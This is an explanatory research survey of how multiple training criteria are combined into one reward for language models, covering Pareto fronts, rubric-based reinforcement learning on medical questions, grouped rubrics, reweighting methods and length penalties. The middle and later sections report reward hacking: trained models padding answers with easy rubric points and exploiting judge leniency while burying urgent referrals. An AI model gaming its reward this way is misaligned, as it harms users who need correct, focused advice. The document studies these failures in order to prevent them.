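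The same argument works for any dent. If one model averages 0.9 and 0.3 and another 0.3 and 0.9, a developer can choose between them at random for each question, and by changing the odds can reach every point on the straight line between the two averages. The set of reachable averages is therefore convex. Qiu and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning when the model may act at random, and show that positive weights then find every Pareto-optimal way of behaving. If the model must always act the same way in the same situation, a weighted sum can miss some of them.

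The mixture needs only a few strategies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for a related kind of decision problem, that a mixture of at most K fixed strategies can represent an optimal strategy when there are K criteria. A model can also mix without randomness. If a test has 1,000 questions, each with possible answers like A, B and C, the model can answer 500 in the style of A and the rest in the style of C.

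But a reader who asks one question gets one answer, not the average. Half of these readers get an answer they can hardly follow, and the other half get one that is mostly wrong. The lower of the two scores is 0.3 for every answer the mixed model writes, so its expected minimum is 0.3, compared with 0.55 for a model that always writes B.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants balance on average or in each answer. If an answer's value to its reader is the average of its accuracy and clarity, readers gain from the mix, because each gets an answer worth 0.6 instead of 0.55. But a patient asking about an insulin dose needs a reply that is both correct and understandable, and a clear answer to someone else's question doesn't make up for a confusing answer to the patient's.

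If the Chebyshev rule replaces the sum, the winner depends on when the evaluator averages. B wins if the evaluator applies the rule to each answer and then averages the results. If the evaluator averages the scores first, the even mix wins, because it falls short of the ideal by 0.3 on each criterion and B falls short by 0.35. Qiu and colleagues apply the rule to averages, so their guarantee covers the balance of a model's behaviour as a whole, and a model could meet it while giving only lopsided answers.

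The mixing argument is also incomplete on its own terms, because a weighted sum gives no reason to prefer an even mix. With equal weights, always writing A, always writing C and every mixture of the two all score 0.6. If the weight of accuracy rises to 0.51, always writing A scores highest. An even mix can therefore tie for the highest score only when the weights are exactly equal.

Training often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and this does favour mixing. In a formula that Jiang and colleagues use, the trained model's chance of writing a given answer to a question is proportional to the original model's chance multiplied by e^(total/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A, B or C, and the criteria have equal weights. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes A and C 38% of the time each and B 23% of the time.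 With β = 0.01, it writes B only 0.3% of the time. A strong penalty thus keeps some balanced answers, but only because the original model already wrote them.

### The shape of real fronts

Several papers on training language models cite non-convex fronts as a reason to abandon fixed weights, but much of the case is theoretical. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that such fronts "may arise" when developers train a model for several qualities at once, and illustrate this with a schematic drawing. The drawing correctly shows what a weighted sum would miss if the front had that shape, but it isn't a measurement of the shape.

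To fix this, Gu and colleagues treat a user's preference as a direction on the graph. For each preference, they draw a line from the ideal through a compromise point and train the model on high-scoring answers close to that line. In the example, the ideal is 0.9 on both criteria and the lowest scores are 0.3, so equal preferences put the compromise point halfway between, at 0.6 on both. B lies exactly on that line, so the method would select it. Gu and colleagues report better results than five other methods on two tasks. Part of the improvement could come from training on a small set of good answers instead of the full data, so the results don't show that the fronts had dents.

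In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that in reinforcement learning a model's scores depend on its parameters so irregularly that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs. However, an irregular relation doesn't imply a dented front. Jiang and colleagues give a counterexample that is non-convex in terms of the model's choices, but convex when rewritten in terms of how often each choice occurs in each situation. Their guarantee that a weighted sum reaches the whole front depends on this "hidden convexity", which is also an assumption. A real network may be too small, or trained too imperfectly, to reach everything the theory allows.

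Lu and colleagues compared fixed weights with weights that change during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table shows results with one training algorithm, averaged over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model from each run.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
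| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| One third each | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Changing the weights during training made the answers shorter and clearer without lowering accuracy. The fixed weights may have missed answers in a dent in the trade-off curve, or changing the weights may only have made training more efficient. Lu and colleagues' finding that the model learns conciseness faster than accuracy fits the second explanation. The criteria also conflict little in the first three rows, where halving the weight of accuracy and raising that of conciseness by half left both accuracy and conciseness almost unchanged.

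In some of their other experiments, the front shrank to a single point on the graph of accuracy against clarity, because clarity quickly reached its maximum. With two further models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening the answers reduced accuracy, and changing the weights brought only limited gains. If dents in the front were the main problem with fixed weights, changing the weights should bring the largest gains where the criteria conflict.

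*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports another measured case with little conflict, from an automatic search for better harnesses, the programs that let a language model act as an agent. In one test with two objectives, the front held two harnesses early in the search, but by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives. The paper uses the Chebyshev rule and says that the rule's ability to reach the whole front matters only when objectives trade off.

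Clear examples of dented, or concave, fronts come more often from problems designed to have them. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) used a synthetic problem in which 100 runs with random weights failed to cover a concave front. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose the shape of the front in a simulated problem of sharing out a city's resources. These examples confirm the geometry, but they can't show how often such fronts arise with language models.

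The usual experiments would hide dents even if dents were common, for two reasons. First, researchers trace a front by training a model with many weighted sums. When training succeeds, this finds only points on the outer boundary, so the plotted curve looks convex even if the full front has dents. Second, they plot averages over many questions, and averaging has the same effect as mixing. The front of average scores could have no dents even if every question in the test had a balanced answer B that no weights select.

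A direct test would score many answers to each question, find the Pareto-optimal ones for that question, and count how many of them no weights select. Developers who already generate 16 or 32 answers and keep the best have most of the necessary data. They would have to allow for the judge's errors. B is only 0.05 below the line between A and C, so a judge that scored it 0.06 too low on both criteria would put it below the line even though its true scores are above it.

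## What happens when a model is trained on the sum?

A flaw in a weighted sum does little harm in grading unless an answer happens to expose it. Training is more likely to expose it, because over many thousands of answers the model gradually shifts towards whatever earns points most easily. Better weights produced better models in some of the training runs described earlier, but any fixed set of weights still pushes the model towards the easiest points.

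### Why easy points win

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer satisfies criterion i, and let W be the sum of the weights. The expected reward is

E = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / W

Raising pᵢ by 0.01 therefore adds 0.01 × wᵢ/W to the expected reward, however hard the criterion is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a medical rubric in which the right decision about emergency care earns as much as a reminder to stay hydrated. A small model can't do the clinical reasoning reliably, but it can add the reminder to any answer.

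The paper's argument is about the objective and does not prove what training will do. The problem looks worse in a simple model of learning. Suppose each criterion has its own adjustable parameter θᵢ, and the model satisfies the criterion with probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). Training changes θᵢ in proportion to the derivative of the expected reward with respect to θᵢ, which is wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/W. With equal weights, the parameter for a criterion satisfied 1% of the time changes about 25 times more slowly than the parameter for one satisfied half the time, because training can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes.

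Grouping the criteria changes this. If a group scores only when all its criteria are met, and the criteria are independent, its expected contribution is the group's total weight times the product of the probabilities. Raising one probability increases that contribution by the size of the raise times the group's weight times the product of the other probabilities. For example, three equally weighted criteria might be a correct emergency referral, which the model gets right 10% of the time, and two reminders, each of which it includes 50% of the time.

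| Reward | Value of raising the probability: referral | Value of raising the probability: each reminder | Speed of learning: referral | Speed of learning: each reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| All three must hold | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

With the sum, the model learns each reminder almost three times as fast as the referral, whereas with grouping it learns the referral nearly twice as fast as each reminder. Grouping does this by lowering the reward for the reminders, without raising the reward for the referral. Like a gate, it also makes rewards rare. Only 2.5% of answers satisfy all three criteria, so there is an 82% chance that none of eight answers gets a reward.

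Even before any training, the weighted sum can reward changes that make an answer worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. An answer with both edits could therefore score higher than the original. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer helped (−0.3), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8.

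### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The September 2026 paper then trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to test whether they would follow these incentives. The medical questions came from RubricHub, a public collection that gives each question a rubric of about 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question. ByteDance's Doubao-mini marked each answer on every criterion, and the weighted sum was the reward. Training lasted 300 steps of 64 questions each, and the results below are averages over three runs.

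Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the finished models on two measures from HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation, the number researchers usually report. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

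Training on the sum raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the Qwen3-4B experiment, most of the decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

The smaller model's average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. According to one of them, a verbose or indirect referral could distract the user from seeking care.

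Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

The direction of the change is better established than its size. Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and by 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, but by only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is related to the model that supplied the rewards. No physicians judged the trained models. On an existing set of physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched the physicians' nearly as well as the average physician's did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The gap was wider on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

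### Changing only how the criteria combine

The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. The language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a failure clause, which applies if, say, the answer delays urgent care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and the failure clause doesn't apply. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

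For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

- recognising a possible emergency (59 points)
- explaining the likely causes (118)
- describing the tests to expect (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

The group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. An answer that failed to recognise the emergency but satisfied everything else would score 174/233, or 0.75.

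To find out what caused the loss of appropriateness, the paper trained Qwen3-4B with several variants of the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
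| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Changing the weights didn't help either, even though the new scheme tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical ones from 13.5% of the points to about 38%.

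Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while implicit aggregation and ProRubric each recovered a little under two-fifths. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Requiring every criterion to hold also seems unnecessary, because a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3. None of the successful variants scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

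Strictness can even be harmful. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, hard gates did worse than a plain sum. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single group, all eight answers in a set received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, so the model learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

Every variant in the table scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised the weighted sum's appropriateness score to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage reached only 28.4. The methods differed more under a weaker penalty, where ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

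Only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, improved both measures. The examples came from RubricHub, and each had the highest rubric score of six answers. Training on them raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, so rubric scores may still be good for choosing training examples even when they work poorly as a reward. But the training also lowered the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 12 points.

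The results also depend on the subject. The paper reports results for separate models trained for science, dialogue and writing, and compares all four subjects on general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows how much appropriateness changed from the untrained model's level.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
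| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The paper has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them or using implicit aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points, so ProRubric's rewriting probably mattered there too. The science rubrics have only 7.5 criteria on average, and many require a derivation, so an answer can't satisfy them by naming a term.

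It is unclear whether the science answers got worse, because the two judges disagreed. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about 99% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed completeness and focus differently.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

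Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had described a similar reversal in May, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but explained it differently. They attributed it to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They traced the hacking to judges that award points wrongly and rubrics that leave out important faults.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, although its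 reward kept rising.

Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. When the panel saw the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

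Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are lopsided. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be padded, misleading or subtly wrong. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

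This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and comes from one training run per setting. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more of the "contains something" criteria had more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have favoured the untrained model, because they told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

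Missing criteria and a faulty sum would both produce long, padded answers, so padding alone doesn't identify the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests each possible cause while holding the other fixed. Grouping the existing criteria, without rewording them or adding new ones, raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, which missing criteria can't explain. Adding one criterion while keeping the plain sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, to 34.2, so the way of combining scores can't explain that gain. The new criterion required answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

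Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, which is 17.1 points above the plain sum. This is slightly less than 19.0, the total of the individual gains of 10.8 and 8.2. The two causes therefore seem largely separate and similar in size, but together they leave 11 points of the loss unexplained.

This comparison probably makes the missing-criteria explanation look stronger than it is, because the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and carries between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight. ProRubric isn't a pure test of the sum either, since its failure clauses add prohibitions that the original rubric lacked. Without most of those clauses, its appropriateness was 34.5, almost the same as with word-for-word grouping.

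Judging errors are a third possible cause. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, Doubao-lite accepted 27.5% for the untrained model's answers and about 45% for the answers of the model trained on the sum. The trained model may have learned what Doubao judges tend to accept. Grouping could make such errors more frequent. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common type of wrongly awarded credit, at 33%, was for answers that met only some of a criterion's requirements. Grouping turns the whole rubric into criteria with several requirements, so it needs a judge that checks each one.

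Researchers are working on all three causes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases to observe when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and the weights of groups of criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in a fixed set of easy points.

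### Moving weight to unmet criteria

A developer can also keep the sum and change its weights as the model learns. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, reduce the weight of criteria that the model already satisfies. A judge scores a group of eight answers on each criterion from 0 to 10. For criterion k, the method averages these scores, counting the answers with higher rewards more heavily, and divides by 10 to get a saturation level Pₖ. The new weight is proportional to

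wₖ × (1 − Pₖ)²

apart from a small constant that keeps it above zero. The method then rescales the weights so that their sum stays the same. If two criteria have equal weights and saturation levels of 0.4 and 0.8, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

In the earlier example, treating each criterion's probability as its saturation level raises the speed of learning for the referral from 0.030 to 0.056 and lowers it for each reminder from 0.083 to 0.048. The model would then learn the referral slightly faster than each reminder, even though the reward is still a sum at every step.

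Huang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows the average scores. Fixed weights and Focal Reward each have two versions, one starting from equal weights and the other from weights that GPT-4o suggested, and the table uses the better version of each. The veto rule is a form of gate.

| Model | Untrained | Veto rule | Minimum score | Fixed weights | Focal Reward |
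|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The better version of Focal Reward beat the better set of fixed weights in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were largest on the criteria that the untrained model found hardest. For Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, 47.4% of answers passed the hard criteria, up from 39.2% with fixed weights, while the share that passed the easy ones hardly changed. Across the models and subjects, answers were 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights.

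The improvement comes from continually updating the weights. When Huang and colleagues computed the new weights once and froze them, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for equal weights and 48.6 for the full method. This may help explain why a single round of reweighting failed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, because fixed weights keep rewarding a criterion just as much after the model has learned it.

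These experiments don't show whether Focal Reward would have prevented the loss of appropriateness. HealthBench was one of the six benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues did not report a separate score on the physicians' consensus criteria. Moving weight between criteria also can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. If a criterion is mistaken, or the judge wrongly marks it as unmet, the method keeps that criterion's weight high because the model never appears to satisfy it.

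### Length penalties

Because longer answers have more chances to earn points, some health evaluations now adjust for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that long answers can raise HealthBench scores without being more useful. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how much the score rose with length, and now subtracts that amount. The adjusted score is

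s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the original score, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c depends on the test. On a scale of 100, each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hardest questions and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. On the physicians' consensus criteria, the ones that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses for appropriateness, it costs only 0.20. Those criteria evidently offer little reward for adding material.

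Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. Of the five OpenAI models in the system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted HealthBench score, 64.2, and the lowest adjusted one, 50.9. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters, and its score fell from 58.4 to 56.5.

The gap between a model's adjusted and unadjusted scores also indicates how long its answers were. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the adjustment lowered the score of the clinical model KMed-31B by about 16 points and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol by about 2. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* estimates from these gaps that KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700.

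The adjustment is less suitable for very long or very short answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers averaged 11,700 characters after training on the sum, and the adjustment would subtract 58 points from the HealthBench score of an answer that long. OpenAI's models write much shorter answers, so a linear adjustment may not be accurate at that length. A blank answer that triggered no penalties would gain 12 points.

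Developers can also tune a system to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating medical agents whose answers scored 0.71 on HealthBench Professional when they were 4,000 to 5,000 characters long and 0.68 when they were 2,000 to 3,000. If those scores don't already include the penalty, applying it puts the shorter answers ahead by about 0.03. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. Answers below 2,000 characters scored lowest, at 0.47, because they left out required content.

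A length penalty lowers the score for a necessary warning as much as for padding of the same length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore combines length adjustment with a gate. Any answer with a safety-critical error scores zero, however short it is. For other answers, the adjustment depends on how far their length is from the median for that type of question, which is 1,151 characters for standardised cases.
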